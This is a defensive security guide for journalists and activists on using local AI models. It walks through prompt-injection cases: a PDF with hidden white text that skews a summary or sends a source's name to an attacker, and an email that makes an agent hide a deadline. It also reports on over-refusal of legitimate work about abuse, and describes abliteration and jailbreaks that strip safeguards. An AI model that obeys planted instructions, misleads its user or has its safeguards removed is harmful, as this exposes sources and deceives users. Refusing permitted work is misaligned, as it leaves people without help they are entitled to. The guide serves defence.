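Suppose a man who says he works at a ministry emails a reporter a PDF containing 60 pages of contracts. Nearly all of it is genuine, but page 41 has a paragraph in white text on a white background, addressed to any AI model that reads the file. It claims that a court order covers the payments to a certain company, so a summary must leave them out and describe the tender as properly run. The reporter sees a blank space, but the program that extracts the PDF's text ignores text colour, so the model receives the paragraph with the rest.

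If the model can only answer in text, the worst result is a misleading summary that omits the payments but may still read well and quote real clauses. The reporter might drop the lead, or publish that the documents show nothing improper. But nothing has left the laptop, and the reporter would uncover the trick by reading the contracts.

In a very similar scenario from the competition, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and an attacker controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. Instructions in that email made the agent mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, which still looked normal.

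Lawyers have good reason to worry about the text-only version. In a lawsuit, the other side supplies thousands of pages and can guess that somebody will use AI to sort them. (Hiding instructions in them would be very risky for a law firm, but a client or a third party might do it first.)

Now suppose that the reporter's model is an agent that can search the documents folder and open web pages. This time the hidden paragraph tells it to verify the contracts before summarising them, by finding the reporter's notes on ministry contacts and opening a web address with those notes at the end. The agent reads the notes and requests the page. The page doesn't need to exist, because the attacker's server records every address requested, and this one contains the source's name. The agent then writes an accurate summary, so the reporter has no reason to be suspicious. The agent's log lists the request,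 but such logs are so long that Dziemian and colleagues doubt people can usefully check them.

The file never went to an AI company, and the source is exposed all the same.

Some chat windows automatically load images that an answer links to, so even a text-only model can leak information. A hidden instruction can make the model write an image link that contains a phrase from elsewhere in the conversation, and the window sends that phrase out when it fetches the image. This works only if the computer is online, and it can leak only what is in the conversation.

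### Taking away the connection

According to Access Now, Simon Willison, the developer whose tests of Qwen appear earlier, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Data theft needs all three, so removing one prevents it. Reporters can't give up private data or documents from strangers, so the one they can remove is the agent's connection to the outside world.

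| Setup | The worst that a hidden instruction can do |
|---|---|
| Text answers only, offline | Produce a misleading answer |
| Text answers and web search | Also put private phrases into search queries |
| Agent with access to files, offline | Alter or delete files, or write false notes that the reporter later trusts |
| Agent with access to files, online | Steal any file the agent can open |

Disconnecting the laptop works better than relying on the model to refuse because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A well-trained model refuses most of the time, but an attacker can keep rewording the document until it complies. Without a connection, even a fooled model can't send the notes. Drawing on the competition, Dziemian and colleagues similarly argue that training alone won't solve the problem, and that designers should limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering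 them.

Running the agent on one's own machine doesn't provide this protection. Access Now reports that OpenClaw, a free self-hosted AI assistant, let thousands of people set up agents with "abysmal security settings".

An offline agent can still do damage if it can write to files, and anything it writes may leave the laptop later through a synced folder. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the documents for one job, in a folder that contains nothing else. Most summaries and translations don't require an agent, so the user can switch off the runtime's tools for them.

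A written warning is an extra defence that is easy to add. Reflection added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions (often called the system prompt), telling it to treat whatever its tools return as data and never as orders. The share of attacks that hijacked the model fell from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS 120B, from 17.9% to 0.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T. The models did their ordinary work about as well as before. Most runtimes have a box for standing instructions, so a local user can do the same. But the test used the same attack with and without the warning, and an attacker who expects the warning can write around it. Even in this test, about one attack in 19 still succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B.

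Hidden text is fairly easy to remove. Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, turns each page into an image and can then read the text back, which drops anything a person couldn't see. This doesn't remove visible instructions, such as those in the middle of a long annex that nobody reads.

Users can also run a rough test of their own model by adding a harmless instruction to a few public documents, such as a request to end the summary with the word "pineapple", and checking how often the model complies. A model that regularly complies shouldn't be used to summarise documents from unknown senders unless somebody also reads the originals. A model that never complies may still be vulnerable to instructions written by a skilled attacker.

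### Political subjects and Chinese models

A model's training can also make it fail without a hostile document. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers there train their models accordingly. The effects of that training are in the weights, so running the model locally doesn't remove them.

The security company CrowdStrike found an odd effect of this on computer code. Small organisations increasingly ask AI to build things like tip forms and databases of testimony, where flaws in the code can expose people. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the standing instructions that differed only in a phrase about who the code was for. Repeating each combination five times made 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored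 the security of each answer, and its verdicts on vulnerable code were 91% accurate when checked against a human's on a sample of 85.

With no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers had severe flaws. When the phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

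The Tibetan figure is less reliable than it looks. Each version of the phrase got 250 answers, so the comparison is between about 48 flawed answers and about 68. If the phrase made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large roughly 3% of the time, so a few such gaps would be expected among 120 altered phrases. The effects also clustered on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which is more persuasive evidence.

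In a follow-up experiment, closer to what an activist group might do, the researchers asked R1 for a web app with member accounts for a Uyghur community. The app looked finished, but anybody could open the administrator's page and see the members' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, and 35% of the versions protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

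CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have built in a deliberate backdoor by training the model to write bad code. It suggests the bad code is a side effect of training the model to favour the Communist Party's positions, which may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and to behave badly when they appear. Nobody has confirmed this.

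*What's in America's Code?*, from the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, is the nearest thing to a retest on newer models. It covers four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and the American Claude Opus 4.6, in trials that Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* dates to May 2026. When the standing instructions mentioned a US federal agency, three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, one of them by 130%. Kimi's code didn't change, and Claude's got no worse.

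This supports CrowdStrike's general finding that an irrelevant phrase can change the quality of the code, but it isn't a strong test. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity to the US government, so it has an interest in the result. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, and those may not be typical. Some trigger phrases mentioned an American journalist covering China or a Uyghur human rights group, but the headline result concerns federal agencies.

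The evidence on censored answers is more consistent. CrowdStrike found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without a company filter, so the refusal must come from the model itself. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a similar request in the Booz Allen tests, reasoning that China bans the group. Kimi K2.5 gave the same reason. When asked for a tip-line app for Chinese whistleblowers, Qwen3-Coder reproduced the Chinese state's description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult.

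Booz Allen also gave the models pairs of tasks for American agencies that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. It reports that the Chinese models helped with the task about Russia and refused the one about China "in all cases". That can't be true, because the refusal rates in its own chart go no higher than 80%, but the models clearly refused the tasks about China more often. CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

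A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to try another model. Bias is harder to spot in a summary that adopts Beijing's wording or leaves out an official's role, and none of these tests measured summaries. Someone working on Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong or Taiwan should use a non-Chinese model, or run the same documents through two models from different countries and compare the results. For most other subjects this bias probably matters little. Because these studies looked for the Chinese government's influence, they can't show whether another country's models are neutral about its own government.

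### When refusals get in the way

Safety tuning also stops people from doing legitimate work. A lawyer for abuse survivors, a researcher who reads extremist forums and a reporter who reads torture testimony all handle text that looks like what developers train models to avoid.

Reflection tested open-weight models on 100,000 ordinary prompts from real users, and the models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. Beam refused 2.3% of these prompts but did much worse on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects such as violence, child safety and hate speech. It answered 87.7% of the clearly harmless ones and 70.8% of those in a grey area. People who document abuse probably make many requests of both kinds.

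Refusals are especially harmful when a group processes files in bulk. If a model sorts 2,000 testimonies by type of abuse and refuses 3% of them, 60 will be missing from the results, and they are probably among the most graphic. A script that records refusals as "no abuse found" would hide these cases. The script should count refusals separately, and a person should read those files.

Hosted services can be stricter still, because the provider adds filters around the model. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the data from the break-in. Leading American models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A group that wants to examine a suspicious attachment could face the same refusals,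 and the looser safeguards of an open-weight model are an advantage for that job.

When a local model refuses a request, users can first explain the purpose in the prompt, then try a model from another developer. Some people go straight to a modified version with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. Abliteration finds the pattern of activity that goes with refusing and edits the model's weights to suppress it. This doesn't take much money. A report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model "for a few thousand dollars in compute". The report is an argument against Chinese AI, but CAISI also states that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

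Modified versions have their own problems, including malware that attackers have distributed under these labels. CAISI tested only models with their own safeguards intact, so its hijacking results don't apply to edited copies. R1 tends to plan an answer and then refuse, which suggests that an edited version could write the code for Falun Gong. But removing refusals doesn't make a model's answers neutral, and one that has learned to call the group a cult may still do so. A reporter who needs such a model should keep it offline, without tools, and use it only for the files that the ordinary model refuses.

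### Nobody watching

A company that hosts a model can monitor conversations for users who are in danger or may harm others. It can show a crisis line number or have staff review conversations its filters flag. A local model has none of these safeguards unless the user builds them. For a reporter with a confidential source, this is mostly a benefit, because such monitoring leads OpenAI to report some users to the police.

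When a model runs locally, its own training is the only safeguard left. This is a drawback for people in distress, and those who read testimony about torture or child abuse all day are at some risk of becoming distressed. The quality of that training varies. In Reflection's evaluation of harmful requests about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, Beam refused or redirected the user 87% of the time, GPT-OSS 120B 72% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 50%. Reflection counted any attempt to answer as a failure, even one that held back the dangerous details, so the true rates of safe responses are probably somewhat higher.

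Jailbreaks also matter once other people can use the model. If a charity puts a chatbot for abuse survivors on its own server, or a newsroom shares one agent among 40 staff and freelancers, the person typing may not be the one who needs protection. Reflection simulated users who began with a legitimate task and then pushed an agent towards a harmful one for up to 15 turns. GPT-OSS 120B complied in 47% of the sessions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 4.4%.

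An organisation in that position should choose a model that resists both kinds of attack, and give the agent only the files that every user may see. The page should always display the crisis line's number, so that users see it whatever the model writes. The organisation also has to decide whether anyone reads the conversations. Someone who reads them may notice a survivor in danger, but police can seize the record they read from.

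## Protecting what stays on the computer

Running a model locally keeps the record of the work on the user's own disk, where anyone who gets into the computer can read it. How much they find depends partly on the program used to run the model.

### What the programs save

For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered ten prompts in each program, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio had saved all ten prompts and answers in readable text files, along with the times and the model's name. Ollama had saved the ten prompts typed at its command line but not the answers. llama.cpp kept no history of its own, though the operating system's list of past commands included any prompt typed as part of a command. When Murtuza used llama.cpp's interactive mode, no prompts remained on the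 disk.

If a reporter asks LM Studio to summarize a leaked memo and then deletes the PDF, the program may still have its own copy of the PDF in one folder, the extracted text in another, and the request and summary in a chat file whose name encodes when the chat began.

Deleting a chat inside the program doesn't always remove it. In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) ran 100 chats in each of five programs on Windows, deleted 50 with the program's own controls and tried to recover them.

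| Program | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Uploads not supported |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported |

Jan had copied every conversation into a log, which the delete button didn't erase. Chatbox makes backup copies of its chat file. Msty deleted the message but not the attached file.

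The zeros do not rule out traces elsewhere on the computer, because the researchers searched only the files the programs normally use, not Windows' automatic snapshots, memory, or the disk space that deleted files had occupied. Murtuza considers LM Studio's chats "highly recoverable" from that space, though most modern drives clear it fairly soon. The tests used versions from early 2025, and an update can change what a program keeps.

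The names of deleted models can also remain on the computer. Jeong and colleagues recovered them for Ollama, LM Studio, Msty and Jan. These names seldom matter, but a prosecutor might try to use one containing "uncensored" against the computer's user.

The operating system may write text to disk when memory runs short, and a full backup will include LM Studio's folders. Cloud syncing often covers only the desktop and documents folders, so it may miss the chat history but copy a summary saved in one of them. On some newer Windows PCs, the Recall feature saves regular screenshots if the user has turned it on.

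Users can check their own setup by putting a nonsense phrase such as "purple walrus treaty" in a test prompt and a test document, deleting both, and searching the disk for the phrase. Murtuza's experiment similarly planted unique keywords in its prompts. On a Mac or Linux machine, the command `grep -rl "purple walrus treaty" ~` lists the files in the home folder that contain the phrase. It misses compressed or encoded copies, so an empty result doesn't prove that no copies remain.

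Hosted services also leave traces on the user's computer. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports recovering chat history from the computer even after it was deleted. Someone who uses that app may therefore have copies of their chats on the laptop as well as at OpenAI.

### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. She had nearly 1,200 confidential sources in more than 120 federal agencies, but the investigation concerned only Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor the FBI had arrested six days earlier for allegedly keeping classified documents. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), the Justice Department had never before raided a journalist's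 home in a national security leak investigation.

The agents took her phone, her own laptop, a laptop issued by the *Post*, an external drive, an audio recorder and a Garmin watch, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026).

The warrant covered far less than that. Magistrate Judge William Porter had rejected earlier drafts, partly because the government seemed to be trying to collect information about her other sources, and finally allowed only records since 1 October 2025 that came from Perez-Lugones or related to him. But agents who seize a laptop get everything on it. According to Porter's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), issued on 24 February in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, the government later acknowledged that it had grounds for only a small fraction of the material.

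The agents had mixed success in opening the devices. The work laptop unlocked with Natanson's fingerprint. According to a reader's summary of an Ars Technica report, posted as a comment under Schneier's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (2026), she had told the agents she didn't use biometrics. Perhaps she had registered a finger when the *Post* issued the laptop and never used it again. Anyone who thinks fingerprint unlocking is off on their computer should check the settings.

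Her iPhone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables features attackers often exploit and restricts cable connections while the phone is locked. Schneier's post quotes the government's filing: "Because the iPhone was in Lockdown mode, CART could not extract that device." CART is the FBI's forensic team. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* dates the filing to 30 January, 16 days after the search. For the last nine of those days, a court order barred the government from reviewing the data. The phone withstood the FBI's early attempts, but nobody outside the government knows whether it would withstand a longer effort.

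The investigators had already seen Signal messages between Natanson and Perez-Lugones when they searched his phone, so her own precautions did not protect those messages.

On 21 January Porter ordered the government to preserve the data without reading it. The government wanted a "filter team" of its own staff to sort the material and pass only the relevant part to prosecutors. Porter refused on 24 February, comparing this to leaving "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". He ruled that the court would search the devices itself and return everything the warrant didn't cover. He relied on a 2019 appeals court ruling about a search of a Baltimore law firm, so lawyers whose files agents have seized can make the same argument.

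He also criticised the prosecutors for failing to mention the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that, with narrow exceptions, forbids searches for material that someone holds in order to publish. The law isn't limited to professional journalists, so an activist who publishes reports may be able to use it.

On 4 May, Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's decision in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. He concluded that the Act bars the government from searching the protected material on these devices, even if classified documents are mixed in with it. When Trenga ruled, Porter had not yet carried out the review or decided when Natanson would get the devices back. The Reporters Committee's timeline lists no later ruling. Natanson says her sources went silent after the search.

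### If she had kept a local chat history

None of the rulings mentions a local model. If Natanson had used LM Studio on the work laptop, agents who unlocked it with her fingerprint could have opened the program and read her chats. She used Signal on both her phone and her computer, so an unlocked computer might also have shown messages that the FBI couldn't extract from the phone.

Agents would have found a hosted account almost as easily, because people usually stay logged in. But a warrant for a laptop doesn't automatically cover data on a company's servers, while a local chat history is stored on the laptop itself.

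A chat history could also have strengthened the government's case for reading everything, which was that a judge couldn't recognise all the relevant material. For example, Natanson might have emailed her editor classified details from an unnamed source, and only an expert would know where they came from. A local chat history could contain many such passages, pasted in or summarised without the source's name. Trenga thought the court could handle the review, and the government had to propose search terms, some of which it could keep secret from Natanson.

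Her prompts would probably count as "work product" under the Act, since the definition includes a writer's impressions, conclusions and opinions. The Act gives work product its strongest protection, but it protected her only after the agents had taken the laptop and her lawyers had gone to court.

The FBI could not have read a chat history on the phone unless it could extract the data. On the personal laptop, the history's security would have depended on whether she had encrypted the disk and shut the machine down. The external drive could have been the weakest point, because an unencrypted backup of either laptop would have contained the same chats in readable form. The recorder might have held the original interviews, even if she had transcribed them offline.

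### Encryption, passwords and fingerprints

Disk encryption scrambles everything on the disk, and the computer normally needs a password to unscramble it. It is called FileVault on a Mac and BitLocker or "device encryption" on Windows, and most versions of Linux offer it during installation. It covers chat files, caches, logs and the remains of deleted files, so users don't have to find each one. Murtuza assumed an unencrypted disk. Backup drives need their own encryption.

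Disk encryption gives full protection only while the computer is off. Once the user has started the computer and logged in, the key stays available, even when the screen is locked or the lid is closed. Someone who seizes a locked laptop therefore needs only a flaw in the lock screen or the owner's fingerprint to read the files. Police in Jordan used a student's face to unlock a device. If the laptop is off, they need the password.

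The password's strength then matters. If an attacker copies the disk and can try 10,000 passwords a second, eight random lowercase letters, with 26⁸ or about 209 billion combinations, would take at most eight months to guess. Six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 have 7,776⁶ or about 2 × 10²³ combinations, which would take hundreds of billions of years to try. Modern laptops also have a security chip that limits guessing, but a long password doesn't rely on it.

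By default, many Windows laptops unlock the disk automatically at start-up, so only the login screen protects the data. A start-up PIN, available in the Pro edition, fixes this. Windows also often stores a recovery key in the user's Microsoft account, where investigators can get it with a warrant. Users can delete that copy and keep the key on paper, away from the laptop.

After a restart, a Mac requires the password before it will accept a fingerprint, but some Windows laptops accept a fingerprint straight away. The simplest precaution is to turn off fingerprint and face unlocking on any machine that holds confidential work, and to shut it down every night. The FBI came to Natanson's door at 6:05 a.m., when a laptop shut down at bedtime would still have been off. Shutting down has to be a habit, because rushing to do it when agents knock could look like obstruction.

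American judges disagree about whether police can force people to unlock a device with a finger or face. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a forced thumbprint had violated a defendant's right against self-incrimination, but a court in a California case had ruled the opposite the year before. Courts are generally more reluctant to make someone reveal a password, though they disagree on that too. In Britain police can formally demand a password or key, and refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

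### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

A reporter who deletes chats and caches after each assignment might expose a week of material in a raid instead of two years' worth. This works only if the program really deletes them, and the user must stop deleting once a lawsuit or investigation is likely.

Keeping records only briefly can also help the government get a warrant. Natanson and Perez-Lugones had set their Signal messages to disappear after a day. Porter approved the search partly for that reason, and later explained that he had been persuaded evidence could be destroyed. A judge who worries about this is less likely to insist on a subpoena, which gives the recipient time to object. Under the Act, the risk of destruction can't justify a search for work product, but it can justify one for other documents. Routine deletion under a standing rule still seems worth it.

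An old laptop with enough memory can serve as a separate computer for sensitive work. The user never connects it to the internet and switches it on only for that work. Agents searching the home will still find it, as they did both of Natanson's laptops, but it will probably be off when they arrive. Keeping the files there also lets the user travel without them. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that American border agents can search a phone by hand without any suspicion, as Cope and Castillo (2026) report in *The Fourth Circuit Says Border Agents Can Search Your Phone By Hand*. An agent searching by hand could easily read a list of chat titles.

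Spyware on the computer can read everything the model reads. Disk encryption does not prevent this, because the runtime needs documents as ordinary text and the spyware runs on the same unlocked machine. A saved chat history increases the damage because the spyware can copy months of old work at once instead of waiting for the user to reopen each document. Keeping the computer offline helps protect the files because spyware has no connection to send them through, although it could still copy them to a USB stick that the user moves between machines.

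Colleagues are a smaller threat and easier to guard against. Separate user accounts and a screen that locks quickly will stop most of them, but anyone with an administrator's password, including the IT department on an employer's laptop, can usually open the other accounts' files.

| Measure | Against seizure | Against spyware | Against a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption, computer off | Strong with a long password | None once the user logs in | Strong |
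| Locked screen, computer on | Fails if police have a way past the lock | None | Usually enough |
| No fingerprint or face unlocking | Removes the quickest way in | None | Little |
| Deleting chats after each job | Leaves only recent work to find | Leaves only recent work to copy | Leaves less to read |
| Separate offline computer | Good if it is off | The strongest option here | Strong if nobody shares the password |

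### One laptop or an office server

Organisations can instead run the model on a server in the office and let staff use it through a browser. A raid on a reporter's flat may then turn up no chat history. If the laptop is unlocked and still logged in to the server, whoever seizes it can get into the server, but the office can cancel that login within minutes. It can't block access to files saved on the laptop in the same way. The office should cancel the login without deleting anything, because the chats may now be evidence.

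The server also concentrates risk. Many of the web interfaces that people add to Ollama store chats in a single database. By default, Open WebUI, one of the most popular, keeps all its users' chats together and lets administrators read them. A single seizure, break-in or dishonest administrator could expose the whole newsroom's chats. Disk encryption helps less than on a laptop, because a server is nearly always on.

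Access control has to cover documents as well as chats. If everybody's files go into one search index, a reporter who asks about a minister may get an answer drawn from a colleague's confidential interview. Each investigation needs its own index, which only the people working on it can search.

Logs help catch an intruder or a colleague who opens files without permission, but they also identify other users. Ollama's log records the time of each request and the network address it came from, and LM Studio keeps similar records when it runs as a server. An investigator who knows when a leaked memo arrived could use such a log to work out which reporter's computer was used to ask about it. The office can reduce this risk by recording who connected but not what they typed, and by deleting the log after a few weeks.

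The choice also affects who receives a legal demand. On the day of the search, prosecutors sent the *Post* a subpoena for substantially the same information they sought from Natanson's home. The *Post* could contest the subpoena, and its lawyers contacted the government that day, but Natanson lost her devices before anybody could object. A freelancer with everything on one laptop could lose it the same way, without the *Post*'s lawyers to help. American police can search newsrooms too. The Supreme Court allowed it in 1978, and the Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in response, favours subpoenas but doesn't rule out warrants.

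An organisation may also have to hand over more than the investigators need. In a different leak investigation, a judge ordered LinkedIn to disclose 18 months of journalists' records, covering a period in which they had reported on nearly 1,000 stories. The order would have identified every confidential source they had communicated with there. LinkedIn appealed, and in November 2026 the appeals court found the order far too broad but refused to cancel it (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). The judge now has to narrow it. A newsroom server that keeps 18 months of chats could attract a similar order, and deleting chats after 30 days would leave much less to disclose.

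An employer may also be able to unlock a reporter's laptop. Companies that manage staff laptops usually hold a recovery key for each encrypted disk, so investigators who have the laptop could try to get the key from the employer. Reporters should ask the IT department who holds their key and how the newsroom would respond to a subpoena for it.

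## Keeping an offline system patched and up to date

Spyware can't send files from a laptop that never goes online, but such a laptop doesn't update itself either. People keep finding security flaws in runtimes, the programs that run the models, and each flaw remains until the user installs the patch. The weights keep the weaknesses they had when downloaded, because nobody issues patches for them. The model's training data also ends at a fixed date, so its advice on law and digital security becomes less reliable over time.

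### Security flaws in the runtime

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the data-security company that discovered it, describes a flaw in Ollama that let strangers read its memory. The attacker sends Ollama a model file labelled as containing far more data than it does. While converting the file, Ollama reads past the end of the file into neighbouring memory and saves what it finds there in a new model. The attacker then tells Ollama to upload that model to a server they control. The attack takes three requests and no password, and the stolen memory can include prompts, documents and other users' chats.

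Ollama's developers released the fix on 25 February 2026, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The American government's database of security flaws had no entry for the flaw until 4 May (NIST, 2026), so for almost ten weeks, people who wait for a warning before updating would not have found one there.

Ollama's Windows updater didn't check that an update was genuine before running it, and it let the update server choose where on the disk to save the file. An attacker who controlled the server that Ollama contacted could therefore plant a program that ran at every login. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), the security firm Striga reported the flaws on 27 January and made them public 90 days later, when they still hadn't been fixed. The interim advice was to turn off automatic updates. Users who followed it should install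 new versions by hand and leave the updater off until the release notes list a fix.

Open WebUI, the browser interface that many offices add to Ollama, had a flaw that attackers could exploit by tricking a user into connecting it to a hostile model server. Staff can make such connections only if the administrator allows them. The hostile server could reply with program code instead of text, and the user's browser would run it (Simonovich, 2026, *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution*). The code could steal the token that kept the user logged in, giving the attacker access to all of that person's chats and uploaded documents. The developers released their first patch 11 days after the report, but it was incomplete.

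| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, memory leak | A network connection to Ollama | Fixed 25 February 2026, public in early May |
| Ollama for Windows, updater | Control of the server that supplies updates | Reported 27 January 2026, still unpatched on 10 May |
| Open WebUI, account takeover | A user who adds the attacker's model server | Reported 8 October 2025, public with a fix on 7 November |
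| llama.cpp, RPC server | A network connection to that server | Fixed 24 November 2026, public on 26 November |

The llama.cpp flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity because it could let a stranger run programs on the machine. But the flaw is in the RPC server, an optional component that splits a model across several computers. Anyone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server is unaffected, according to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. Another critical flaw, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026), can be exploited only if the user has turned on an option that puts an idle model to sleep. The two Ollama updater flaws scored lower, at 7.7, but affected Windows laptops with the default settings. A laptop user should therefore check what a flaw requires before looking at its score.

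LM Studio uses llama.cpp to run GGUF files, so its users may have to wait for the company to pass on a fix.

Many people never install the patches. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counted 12,269 Ollama servers open to the internet, and about 1,000 of them still had a 2024 flaw that lets an attacker take over the server. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* found that only about 7% of an undated sample of 4,400 servers ran the latest stable version, though being one version behind isn't always dangerous. Bitsight's *Ollama Global Footprint* lists 5,022 servers with the Bleeding Llama flaw, about a fifth of those it found. It gives the same number for six other flaws, some from 2024, so the figure is probably rough. Scanners can't see laptops behind a home router, and nobody knows how many of those are out of date.

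### Servers that strangers can reach

After an ordinary installation, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, at the address 127.0.0.1. Cyera's advisory is wrong on this point. Changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting to `0.0.0.0` makes Ollama accept requests from every network the computer is connected to. People do this to use the model from a phone or share it with a colleague. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi can then get in. A home router usually blocks requests from the rest of the internet, but on a rented server anyone online can get in.

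People can also expose a server without changing that setting. Many tutorials install Ollama with Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages, and the usual command makes Ollama reachable from other machines. Docker also bypasses `ufw`, a common Linux firewall, so a `ufw` rule doesn't block access. Putting `127.0.0.1:` in front of the port number in the command fixes this, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

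Estimates of how many Ollama servers are open to the internet range from under 8,000 to Cyera's 300,000, partly because the scans count different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, done with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on a single day, 10 November 2026. An earlier count in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600, of which 1,500 answered a test question. The number open on any given day is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

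Other AI tools have the same problem, and it is growing. Censys found that the number of exposed AI tools rose by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). In another scan, only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services required a login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

Rapid7 studied 7,675 of these servers and found signs of strangers on 4,209 (55%), Cornelißen reports. Most of the signs were markers in the list of installed models, which suggest that somebody had tested whether the server would obey commands. On 55 servers, model names contained paths to files such as the password list, though this doesn't prove that anyone obtained the files. If a newsroom has connected its documents to an open server, a stranger may not need to break in, because they could ask the model to summarise the documents, as SentinelLABS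 points out.

LeakIX blames Ollama's developers, who since 2023 have turned down requests for a built-in login and tell users to put a separate program in front of Ollama instead. That works, but few people without technical training will do it.

Ordinary browsing can also expose the laptop if Ollama is set to `0.0.0.0`. A web page is supposed to exchange data freely only with the site it came from, but an attacker can change that site's address to 127.0.0.1 while the page is open, so that the page's requests go to Ollama on the visitor's own machine. Ollama normally blocks this, but skips the check with that setting. The security company Oasis used the method against NemoClaw, Nvidia's kit for running agents, and showed that a page could add hidden instructions to every later conversation. Nvidia fixed this on macOS and Linux but only added a warning on Windows, according to The Hacker News'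 *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Nobody had reported a real attack by late August.

A reporter can test a laptop by connecting a phone to the same Wi-Fi and opening the laptop's network address, followed by `:11434`, in the phone's browser. If the page shows that Ollama is running, others on that network can use it too.

It also helps to check that the model is local, because Ollama offers models with `:cloud` in their names that run on the company's servers. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the open servers listed at least one. A reporter who picks one by mistake sends the memo to Ollama's servers. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` turns off cloud models.

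### Weaknesses that stay in the weights

If someone publishes a way to hijack a hosted model, the company that runs it can add a filter the same day, retrain the model or take it offline, and the change reaches all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people download it. Even a new version may not fix the problem. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the safety group FAR.AI, found that a publicly known weakness carried over unchanged to DeepSeek's next model.

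Many people also run near-identical files. SentinelLABS found one 4-bit format on 48% of the servers it observed, and the same three model families ranked highest by every count it used. An attack that works on a popular file may work on most copies of it, and will keep working for as long as people use them.

For someone working alone, the weakness to worry about is that instructions hidden in a document can hijack the model. Replacing the model is worthwhile when a newer version resists this better.

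### Knowledge that stops at the training date

Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and its training data ended in December 2023. A lawyer who still uses it will get the American law on phone-location warrants as it stood two and a half years before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. The training data also predates *Heppner*, so the model is a bad source on whether a client's prompts are privileged. If a reporter asks whether their version of Ollama is safe, the model might answer yes because its training data doesn't cover the Bleeding Llama vulnerability.

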